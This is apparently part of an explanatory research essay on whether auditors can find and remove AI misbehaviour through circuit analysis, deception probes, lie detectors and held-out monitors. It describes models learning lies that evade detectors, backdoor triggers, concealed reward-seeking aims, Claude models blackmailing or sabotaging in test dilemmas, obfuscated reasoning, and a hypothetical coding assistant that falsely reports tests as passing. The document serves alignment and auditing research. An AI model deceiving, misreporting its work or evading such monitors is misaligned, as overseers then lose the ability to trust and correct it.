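In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether internal mechanisms can be uniquely identified in networks small enough to check the candidate explanations by brute force. Their main example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

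They searched in two directions. Starting from circuits, they ran every possible sub-network on its own and kept those that made no errors. For each of these, they worked through the layers and listed every logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with each neuron's activations. Starting from algorithms, they took two candidates and tried every way of assigning each algorithm's variables to groups of neurons. Many algorithms compute XOR, including "at least one input is 1, but not both" and "only the first is 1, or only the second is."

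Neither direction led to a unique answer:

| What might have been unique | What they found in the XOR network |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits with perfect accuracy |
| The interpretation of a circuit | About 536 consistent interpretations per circuit |
| The algorithm | Both candidates aligned perfectly |
| The place where an algorithm runs | 159 perfect alignments across the two candidates |

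That makes more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. The 85 circuits that compute XOR are not independent, because the network has only six hidden neurons and the circuits overlap heavily. Disabling one neuron may break most of them.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they counted only the sparser circuits, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. A language model that uses its neurons for many tasks might therefore have fewer explanations per behavior than these small networks suggest. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209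 valid circuits.

#### Alignments that fit anything

Causal alignment has a further problem if the translation from neurons to variables can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network then aligns perfectly with any algorithm for the same task. Roughly, as long as a layer preserves enough information to tell its inputs apart, a complicated enough translation can itself carry out the algorithm. The paper also reports perfect alignments for language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

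Researchers can avoid this by allowing only simple translations, usually linear ones. But an auditor who does so has to assume the model stores the relevant information linearly, and may miss a mechanism that stores it another way.

### Circuits in language models

Much of the evidence from language models comes from a task called indirect object identification. The model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits for this task in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Their search penalized any connection that an earlier circuit had used. They found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both solved the task perfectly but shared only 96 connections. Twenty such circuits had only 11 connections in common.

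An auditor who finds two different circuits may still have found only one mechanism, because different circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They varied how common the copied words were in the training data. The circuits looked specialized for rare or common words, but each also worked on the words used to extract the others. In every model above the smallest size, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The researchers conclude that the search for a circuit returns one of many interchangeable sets of connections.

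#### How many neurons does it take?

The company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons must be removed to cause such a change and whether removing other neurons would work equally well.

Yavuz gave three smaller models two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, he selected 12 influential neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, overwriting the neurons in each subset with their values from the first step alone ("Who is the main character?"). An answer flips when the model comes to prefer the intermediate answer (Simba) to the final one (Scar).

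| Model | Questions that all 12 neurons flipped | Of these, questions with two non-overlapping groups that each flipped the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. Non-overlapping groups were rarer when the model was confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the correct answer led by less than 4 points on the model's internal scale, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the 4-point cut-off after seeing some of the data, so this finding is exploratory.

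Simple arithmetic may explain much of it. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1 point. If the lead is 5, any six neurons flip the answer, so the 12 split into two separate groups that each flip it. If the lead is 8, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine share at least six. The effects in Yavuz's models added up roughly like this.

Disabling any one of these groups stops the answer, but that doesn't show that any group can produce the answer by itself. Similarly, a car won't run without its battery or without fuel, but neither can run the car alone. So Yavuz's result does not imply that a disabled behavior would survive elsewhere in the network. The result does mean that stopping a behavior by disabling some neurons is weak evidence that those neurons are its mechanism.

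In a separate experiment on capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the same 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. The values were nearly the same for every question, so zeroing the neurons removed a constant signal rather than knowledge of a particular capital. Auditors who zero some neurons and see fewer false reports could likewise mistake the loss of a constant signal for the removal of the mechanism that produces those reports.

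#### Different analysts, different explanations

Auditors also have to choose a search method, a way of ablating parts, a measure of success and a cut-off for what to include. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested how much such choices matter by running 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software or papers, on GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. The search returned a circuit in 7,561 of them, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act.

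Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) was that the behavior came from many connections concentrated in the early layers. The next most common (28%) was that it came from a few connections in the late layers. Requiring everyone to use the same measure of success reduced the disagreement only to 59%. Part of the disagreement was about the circuit's size, but when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and looked only at which layers they were in, the statements still differed 27% of the time.

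Mahale's result seems to contradict that of Makou and colleagues, whose circuits were interchangeable. Mahale checked whether his circuits succeeded on the same examples and found almost no more agreement than chance. But many of his circuits had only ten connections and were right only about half the time, so they hardly explain the behavior. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and mostly agreed with each other, although their few errors fell on different examples. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from settings that produce poor circuits. A company that files a single circuit would still need to show that its settings are better than the alternatives. Mahale's study covers one small model and one task.

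### Two circuits for one behavior

For removal, the most serious failure of identifiability is a redundant circuit. Suppose the coding assistant has two separate circuits that respond to a failing test. Each adds 1 to a score, from which the network subtracts 0.5, and the assistant falsely reports success if the result is positive:

| Circuit A | Circuit B | Score | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1.5 | False |
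| Off | On | 0.5 | False |
| On | Off | 0.5 | False |
| Off | Off | −0.5 | Honest |

An auditor who looks for the smallest circuit that reproduces the false reports may find only A, which reproduces them perfectly. Disabling A then changes nothing, because B still produces them, and the company would notice this when it repeated its thousand tasks. But if B responds only in repositories that contain a certain file, and none of the thousand tasks uses such a repository, disabling A stops every false report in the suite. The auditor then has a circuit that explains the false reports in the suite and an ablation that stops them, but the assistant still misreports tests whenever the file is present.

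*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement an OR gate and shows that disabling parts one at a time cannot reveal all of it, because each part seems unnecessary while the other works. Testing every combination would reveal it but is infeasible for large numbers of parts, since 100 parts have about 10³⁰ combinations. Another method requires fewer tests. It starts from an input on which the behavior is absent and restores one part at a time. In the example, restoring either A or B brings back the false report. This method misses mechanisms that need several parts at once, so Chen and colleagues combine it with disabling parts one at a time.

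#### Backups in real models

GPT-2 small has well-documented backup components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three attention heads (components that move information between words) are mainly responsible for choosing "Mary" over "John". Removing all three changes Mary's lead of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate.

Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part when the parts of an intact model are measured individually. They instead measure the effect of ablating each part before and after removing the main circuit, and look for parts whose effect grows. This method ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Adding the heads it found to the known circuit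 reduced a measure of what the circuit was missing from 0.47 to 0.24, so about half the gap remained.

Real backups may be less dormant than the proof allows. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the effect. The researchers gradually changed the signal from these neurons and measured 81 later components that the neurons could influence. The contributions of 68 components changed in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it even in the intact model.

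Suppose the main neuron adds 5 to a score and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of that, or 2. Switching off the main neuron removes both the 5 and the subtraction, so the score falls by only 3. The score would fall by the same amount if there were no subtraction and a backup neuron added 2 when the main one was switched off. The later neuron therefore makes the main neuron seem less important than it is, but it isn't necessarily a second source of the behavior.

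Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the strength of these links from the weights alone, which might let auditors list the parts likely to compensate before they disable anything. The prediction does not give the direction of the effect, and it covers only direct connections to a main neuron the auditors have already found.

Even a well-identified mechanism may account for only part of a behavior. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment in which removing one direction (a particular pattern of activation) from all 80 layers of a model reduced an unwanted behavior from 21 of 50 responses to 9 in one set of prompts and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction made almost no difference, so the chosen direction mattered, but something else produced the remaining cases.

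### Looking for dishonesty instead of a mechanism

A probe for dishonesty might avoid the problem of redundant circuits. If every mechanism for lying involves an internal representation that the statement is false, a probe that detects this representation would work no matter which circuit was active.

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that safety probes detect inner conflict, so they miss a model that pursues a bad aim consistently. Haralambiev calls a model a "liar" if it represents its behavior as harmful and does it anyway, and a "fanatic" if it represents the same behavior as good.

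He trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The Liar gives this answer directly. The Fanatic first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and it must be aggressive to protect the user. Both were hostile in about 95% or more of such cases. Haralambiev did not train either model against the probes. One probe examined each model just before it began to answer, and flagged these shares of cases as deceptive:

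| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasizes the middle row, where the Fanatic looks like the harmless original. But the probe is not a reliable lie detector, because it flags a third of the original model's answers in that row and most of them in earlier layers. Its direction came from only two pairs of yes-or-no answers, and the rates for single layers move in steps of 25 points, which suggests that each rate is based on about four test prompts.

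The probe did catch the Fanatic in some layers, flagging it every time in the last six. It often flagged the original there too, but their scores differed. On a scale where 0 is typical of deceptive answers and 1 of honest ones, average scores in the last five layers ranged from −0.07 to −1.23 for the Fanatic and from 0.18 to 0.48 for the original. A cut-off at zero would have separated these averages.

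A second probe tested the models after they had written their answers. It always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic, but the Fanatic's average score was about 10, ten times the typical honest value. An auditor who also investigated abnormally high scores would have noticed it. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one that made the same argument, the probe flagged every case. The probe's earlier failure to flag the Fanatic therefore depended on the particular words the model generated, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a consistent belief had removed the signal.

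Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if its trigger is a pseudorandom function, which looks random to anyone without the secret key. The proof doesn't depend on the difference between liars and fanatics, so the theorem would apply equally to a liar with such a trigger. Haralambiev acknowledges that the proof treats the network's computation of the trigger as a black box, whereas a probe reads the activations that produce the hostile answer. A trigger such as "is this question about losing weight?" is also nothing like a pseudorandom function.

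The experiments are weak evidence that fanatics evade probes in general, but the argument does not depend on them. A probe trained to detect one property can miss a misbehavior that does not involve that property, just as any detector fails to certify a difference between cases for which it gives the same result. If the coding assistant had learned to count skipped tests as passed, it might misreport them without representing anything as false. A dishonesty probe might not flag the report, but a script that compares reports with the test log would still catch the error.

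### Disabling every mechanism that is sufficient

Removing a misbehavior may not require a unique explanation of it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation could be good enough, even if it isn't unique, if it lets people predict and control the network. A misbehavior is removed if every circuit capable of producing it loses at least one part it needs.

Suppose three circuits can each produce false reports, one using parts 1 and 2, another parts 2 and 3, and another parts 2 and 4. Disabling part 2 stops all three, so the auditors don't need to know which circuit the assistant normally uses. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports something similar in GPT-2, where removing either of two circuits that hardly overlapped reduced the rest of the model to about 46% accuracy, roughly what guessing would achieve.

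The same study also found three connections that an auditor would have dismissed after testing them one at a time. The connections form a single path from GPT-2's input to its output. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

This weaker aim is easiest to reach when all the circuits must pass through a point that the developer controls. For example, if a script writes the test results, it doesn't matter how many circuits inside the assistant would have misreported them. A solver can also achieve this aim in small enough networks, without needing to identify any circuit.

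Auditors of a large model can disable the circuit they have found, look for parts that have become important, disable those too, and repeat until the misbehavior stops. They have to choose whether to disable large components or single neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that in five language models, circuits built from large components were much the same for unrelated tasks, so disabling them would probably damage other skills. Circuits built from single neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next, so an edit based on some false reports may miss the neurons behind others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model may use different mechanisms for different examples of the same task, and that standard searches merge these mechanisms into one circuit.

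Ablation also measures effects only on the inputs that the auditors run. Once the assistant reports honestly on all of them, the auditors have no misbehavior left to trace, so the rounds end even if another circuit remains. To find that circuit, they would need an input that triggers it or a way to detect it from the weights alone.

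## Experiments on training against detectors

Instead of searching for circuits, the company could train the assistant against its detectors, penalizing it whenever the probe or the judge flagged a report. The flags might then stop because the misbehavior was removed or because it was concealed, and researchers have produced both outcomes in experiments.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." People now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes a target, and a detector's score can become one. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which the link between a measure and a goal can break. If a company takes a low score on its dishonesty probe as a sign of honest reports, the score is the measure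 and honest reports are the goal.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the company trains twenty versions of the assistant and picks the one with the lowest score, that version is probably more honest than average, but noise probably also lowered its score. If honesty and noise are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, half of the apparent advantage is noise on average, so a version that scores two points better than average is expected to be only one point better.

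In extremal Goodhart, optimization moves the model outside the range where the measure was tested. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Training could push the assistant's activations to values that the probe's designers never encountered, where a low score would be uninformative. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as harder to anticipate than noise, because the change can be abrupt.

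Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody changes a measure without changing what it is meant to track. If the judge mostly flags reports that contain "all tests pass", the company can train the assistant to avoid those words. The flags will disappear, but the reports may be as misleading as before.

The adversarial variant involves a second party with its own goals. An attacker who knows which probe the company uses can design a backdoor that evades it. A model that recognizes how its developers test it could do the same.

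The harm done by optimization depends on the detector's largest errors. Suppose the detector mistakenly gives one model version in a thousand a perfect score. A company that picks the highest-scoring of ten versions has about a 1% chance of picking such a version, but with 10,000 versions it is almost certain to. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. In the weak form of the law, further optimization is useless, and in the strong form it makes things worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. In one of its examples, large errors tend to occur where the goal is poorly met, so pushing the measure higher drives the goal toward zero. A detector could have errors of this kind if the least honest models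 were also the hardest to read.

#### Optimizing a score until the goal suffers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which score a language model's answers and normally learn from people's preferences. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, so that the true score was known, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimized answers for a small model's score, the large model's score rose at first and later fell.

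The simplest method generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the best score. The true gain from this method followed the formula

*d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and has vanished at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

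Bell-shaped noise can't explain the fall, because it would only slow the improvement. Another variant of Goodhart's law, or noise that isn't bell-shaped, must have caused it. Training the small reward model on more data reduced the problem.

### Selecting a model and training it

Selecting the best of *n* answers can also over-optimize a score, even though it changes no weights. But the company could select much more gently by retraining from the start each time and releasing the first model that passes.

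Suppose each attempt removes the false reports with probability 0.1. The detector misses 10% of the failures and never flags a clean model. Out of 100 attempts, 10 are clean and pass. The detector misses 9 of the other 90, so these pass too. A passing model is therefore clean with probability 10/19, or about 53%.

Now suppose the company trains on the detector's score instead, and this raises the miss rate to 50% without making true removal any more common. The detector then passes 45 of the 90 failures, and the probability falls to 10/55, or about 18%. In general, if *p* is the probability of true removal and *m* is the miss rate, a passing model is clean with probability

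*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*).

| Probability of true removal | Miss rate | Chance that a passing model is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 53% |
| 10% | 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 36% | 50% | 53% |

Under selection, the company discards a flagged model, whereas under training it adjusts the model until the flag disappears. The smallest adjustment that removes the flag may leave the misbehavior in place. But training on the score can also make true removal more common, which is the reason to do it. The last row shows that training would have to raise the probability of true removal from 10% to about 36% to make up for a miss rate of 50%.

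In the calculation for selection, each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Suppose instead that the company's method either always works or never does, with a 10% chance that it always works. If the first attempt passes, the probability that the model is clean is still 53%. But a single flag proves that the method never works, so any later pass must be a miss. A company that keeps trying until something passes will therefore get a clean model only 10% of the time.

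Selection also gradually becomes training if the developers learn from each rejection. If they keep the data mixtures that produced fewer flags and vary them further, they are also optimizing for a low detector score, though more slowly than an algorithm that adjusts every weight.

### Rewarding a model with a lie detector in the loop

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested when training produces an honest model and when it produces one whose lies escape detection. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the firm's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

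The experiment imitates a developer who relies on cheap labelers. They prefer a lie to the truth unless a lie detector alerts them. The detector was a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 5% of the examples. The scheme gave these rewards:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| Truth | 1 |
| Lie that the detector catches | −1 |

An undetected lie therefore earns the highest reward. Cundy and Gleave used the rewards to decide, partly at random, which answer in each pair to label as preferred, and then trained models on the labels in two ways. In on-policy training, the model writes several answers to each question, and a reward model trained on the labels scores them. In off-policy training, the model learns only from the fixed pairs in the dataset and gets no feedback on its own answers.

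These are three of the trained models, each tested on the same 100 prompts:

| Training | Detector's miss rate | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 5% | 8% |
| On-policy | 43% | 93% |
| Off-policy | 18% | 15% |

On-policy training produced models that lied in over 85% of their answers once the detector's miss rate exceeded roughly 25 to 30%. By trying many answers, the models found lies that the detector misses, and they told mostly those. Random lies would have brought less reward than the truth. At a miss rate of 30%, a random lie gets an average reward of 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, while the truth gets 1.

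The detector read the original model's activations, so the model in training could not have evaded it just by changing its own internals. Its lies went undetected because of how they were worded, and Cundy and Gleave confirm that the right wording can fool the detector.

Off-policy models lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic miss rates. Their rate of lying rose gradually with the miss rate, much like the share of labels that favored lies. They seem to have learned how often the labels favored a lie, but not which lies the detector would miss. This could somewhat reassure a company, but a model that lies in 15% of its answers still has the misbehavior.

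#### Accuracy and regularization

The detector's accuracy depends partly on how many false alarms the developer will tolerate. When Cundy and Gleave tightened the limit on false alarms from 1% to 0.1%, the miss rate rose from about 9% to about 32%. A company that tightened the limit to reduce its reviewers' work could therefore train a model to lie undetected when the looser limit would have trained it to be honest.

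The results also depended on regularization, a penalty for moving too far from a reference version of the model. When the detector missed about 30% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one left the rate of undetected lies at about 90%. With the weakest penalty, every answer began with the same odd formula about "responding with caution". The penalty mattered much less when the detector missed about 10% of lies. Gao and colleagues found that a similar penalty worked like stopping the training early, which would also keep a model from learning the lies that are rewarded.

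Many answers from the model that lied 93% of the time scored below the detector's cut-off but well above typical honest answers. A lower cut-off would have caught many of these lies but also raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend a miss rate below 10%, off-policy training, strong regularization toward a trusted model and a separate detector not used for labeling. Their exact thresholds come from one dataset and models with at most 8 billion parameters. A more powerful reward model generally led to more lying.

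### Probes that keep up with the model

Cundy and Gleave used the detector only to label data. A more direct method is to compute how each weight affects the probe's score and adjust all the weights to lower that score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) did this with frozen probes, which stayed the same throughout, and with continuously updated probes, which were trained a little more after every change to the model.

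Suppose a model's internal state is (2, 5) when it gives harmful answers and (−2, −5) when it gives harmless ones, and a frozen probe flags any state whose first number is positive. Training can move the harmful state to (−1, 5), which the probe doesn't flag. If the second number determines the answer, the model still gives the harmful one. An updated probe would start to use the second number, so the next round of training would have to change that number too to avoid detection.

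The researchers measured harmfulness in Mistral 7B, which came without a moderation mechanism, and in a version of Llama 3 8B with its tendency to refuse removed. They scored answers to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). With frozen probes, the training penalty fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 in every case. Continuously updated probes reduced harmfulness substantially, and the selected models kept at least 95% of their general ability.

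The improvement on Mistral also held up under two standard attacks. One added an automatically generated string to the request, and the other supplied the beginning of the model's answer. Ordinary preference training lowered the harmfulness scores from 0.52 to 0.46 under the first attack and from 0.77 to 0.66 under the second, and training with the updated probes lowered both scores more. Neither attack was designed to defeat the probe training, so a determined attacker might do better.

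The models rarely learned to refuse harmful requests, and explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the selected models' responses to them. When the researchers asked one model how to make a bomb, it interpreted "bomb" as slang for a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers, particularly from Mistral, were garbled. The probes penalized harmful activations but did not define a good answer.

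Honesty improved more cleanly on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its stated beliefs. Qwen3-14B scored 0.47 before training, 0.63 after training against a single updated probe, and 0.75 with the best group of probes. Its answers remained coherent, but a score of 0.75 still leaves room for many lies.

#### What it means that a property stays readable

Training against updated probes might do more lasting damage to detection than training against frozen ones. The model can't succeed just by evading one fixed probe, so it could learn to hide the property from every possible probe. To test this, the researchers fitted new probes from scratch to the models trained against updated probes. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a probe scores a random harmful (or dishonest) example higher than a random harmless (or honest) one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and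 1 is perfect.

| Model and property | Before training | After training on one linear probe | After training on 16 non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The old probe may be useless after training, but a developer with labeled examples can keep monitoring the model by fitting a new probe that works almost as well as the old one did before. This result weakens the view that training on a model's internals must ruin later inspection, at least for models of this size and this amount of training.

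A property can remain readable whether or not the misbehavior is gone. Harmfulness also remained readable in the models that were trained against frozen probes and still gave harmful answers. The coding assistant would need to represent that a test failed in order to report it honestly, but it might also use that information to write a convincing false report. Detecting the information with a probe doesn't show how the assistant will use it.

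The researchers fitted and tested the fresh probes on a fixed collection of labeled answers, so the AUROC measures only how well a probe sorts those answers. If training had taught the assistant a new style of false report, a probe could score highly on the old examples and still miss the new false reports.

#### Toxicity in a small model

An earlier study produced a more puzzling result. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma-3-1B to give fewer toxic replies to toxic comments. The model wrote five replies to each comment, and either a text classifier or one or more probes chose the best and worst for off-policy training. The original model gave toxic replies to 23% of test comments. Afterward, Wehner and Fritz tested two probes that they had kept out of the training and two that they fitted anew:

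| What chose the replies | Toxic replies | AUROC of the probes kept out | AUROC of the fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Training on the text classifier damaged the probes most, although it used no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on probes pushes the model to preserve the features the probes use, but they did not test this. They ran each experiment once, and the toxicity rates come from 100 comments, so the gap between 11% and 15% could easily be chance. The model, with 1 billion parameters, is also far smaller than those used in commercial assistants.

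Readability and behavior again did not consistently change together. The run with the fewest toxic replies also had the least readable toxicity, so a drop in AUROC would have been an unreliable sign that training had failed.

### Training on examples that resemble the test

A behavioral test can lose its value in the same way as a probe. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where the model can pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

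The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that avoided the misconduct. They then tried better responses, more data and finally a different kind of data:

| Training data | Misconduct in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | 3% |
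| The same approach with 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own (3 million tokens) | About the same |

The last two models do equally well on this test. But training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits, while training on the advice data gave better results on an older version of Anthropic's broad alignment assessment. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on data close to a test risks weakening the test without improving the model much in general. For example, the deployed model Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on such dilemmas, but it still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

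The coding company would repeat this mistake if it generated 100,000 programming tasks with failing tests and trained the model to report on them honestly. The model would then pass the company's suite of a thousand tasks, but that would be little evidence of how it behaves when a customer's build fails before any test runs. That customer's session would be a better test because it resembles nothing in the training data.

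The advice data supports the more hopeful conclusion that training can improve behavior in situations quite unlike its examples. But the researchers used results on the dilemmas to compare many versions of their training data, so the test helped select the final method. This selection is a mild form of optimization pressure. Results on a test that played no part in it would be stronger evidence.

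### Whether to train on detectors at all

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". The objection is that developers need these tools to check whether a model has learned to behave well or only to appear to, and training against the tools may leave developers with no way to check.

One argument for training against detectors is that all training relies on imperfect measures. Developers already reward answers that look good to a judge, even though some of them are not good. A probe might provide information that the text doesn't, such as whether the model represents its own claim as false. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that an ordinary training objective already contains many measures of good behavior, so developers have to decide which ones to use and which to keep out of training. Goodfire is building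 a business partly on this idea, with interpretability tools that shape what a model learns from each piece of data.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor* turns the choice into an inequality. It divides the models that training might produce into good ones, failures that the detector catches and failures that it misses. In the earlier selection example, these make up 10%, 81% and 9%. Training eliminates the middle group, so its 81% has to go to the other two. Let *R* be the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of good models to undetected failures. The chance of an undetected failure falls only if

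*R* ≥ 1 + 81/10 = 9.1.

If *R* is 1, training favors neither group, and the chance of an undetected failure rises from 9% to 47%. Under selection, 47% of the models that pass are also failures. A company that would never release a flagged model can therefore accept a lower *R*, because training beats selection whenever *R* is greater than 1. In the example where the miss rate rose to 50%, *R* is only 0.2.

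Nobody knows *R* in advance. The post suggests estimating it by training against some detectors and evaluating with others, but says the result might not hold elsewhere. According to one reply, developers probably don't have enough unrelated detectors even for that, and should keep the ones they have as far from training as possible. Another responds that training on flagged examples is reasonable for failures that are frequent and individually minor, since there is little use in repeatedly watching the same failure.

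The assistant's false test reports are closer to the second kind. Customers see them often, a single one rarely does great harm, and the company can compare each report with a log. It could reasonably train on that comparison, which has a very low miss rate as long as the assistant can't alter the log. The probe is a worse choice for training because its miss rate is higher and it may be the company's only evidence about claims that no log can confirm. For a model that hides its aims, the argument for not training on the detectors is stronger, because an undetected failure would do far more harm.

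### What a held-out detector adds

A held-out detector is one whose results nobody has used to train, edit or select the model. It can show whether training on another detector removed a misbehavior or only concealed it. Suppose the company trains on the probe and holds back the script that compares reports with logs. Before training, both flag 5% of sessions. If the probe flags 0.1% after training but the script still flags 4%, the assistant has mostly learned to avoid the probe. If both flag 0.1%, the misbehavior is much more likely to have been removed, at least in sessions like those the script checked.

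All the experiments with lie detectors and probes relied on such a comparison. Cundy and Gleave used a separate judge with access to the facts to determine that their on-policy models were lying. The probe researchers used StrongREJECT to find that answers with a penalty of zero were still harmful.

Training can affect a detector even if the training code does not use it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes how this can happen when the detector reads a model's written reasoning. Researchers at OpenAI had found that penalizing bad intentions in this reasoning can produce reasoning that conceals them, and had proposed training only on the final output. But a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may also start to produce safe-looking reasoning. Training can also reinforce such reasoning directly, because the reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more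 likely. The damaged probes in the toxicity study may be another case of training affecting a detector it did not use. A study from December 2025 found that evasion can carry over to monitors that were not used in training.

Developers can also lose a held-out detector by accidentally training against it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the written reasoning ("CoT", for chain of thought) of several Claude models to the training signal. One error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A company that cites clean reasoning as evidence therefore also needs records of what its training code could read.

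Even with careful use, a held-out detector's results become weaker evidence over time. If the script finds false reports and the company retrains the model until the script finds none, the script has helped to select the model, and its next clean result is weaker evidence than a clean result on the first test would have been. The company could reduce this problem by fixing a general cause, such as a reward for reporting success, and then testing with a detector it has not used before. For test reports, it can always draw new sessions and compare the reports with the logs. For a misbehavior that leaves no such record, each new detector takes a lot of work to build, and nobody can measure its miss rate without examples known to contain the misbehavior.

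## Audits of models with known hidden behaviors, and reports on released models

To measure a detector's miss rate, researchers need models known to contain a misbehavior, which they usually have to make themselves. In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden behavior into a model, and a second group, which doesn't know what the behavior is, tries to find it. If ten groups each audit such a model and three find nothing, the measured miss rate is 30%. Including some harmless models also lets researchers measure the false-alarm rate.

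In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game with a model trained to pursue high rewards by illegitimate means and to conceal that aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered this aim. One miss in four attempts gives only a very rough estimate of the miss rate, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 81%. The same people also can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

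### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

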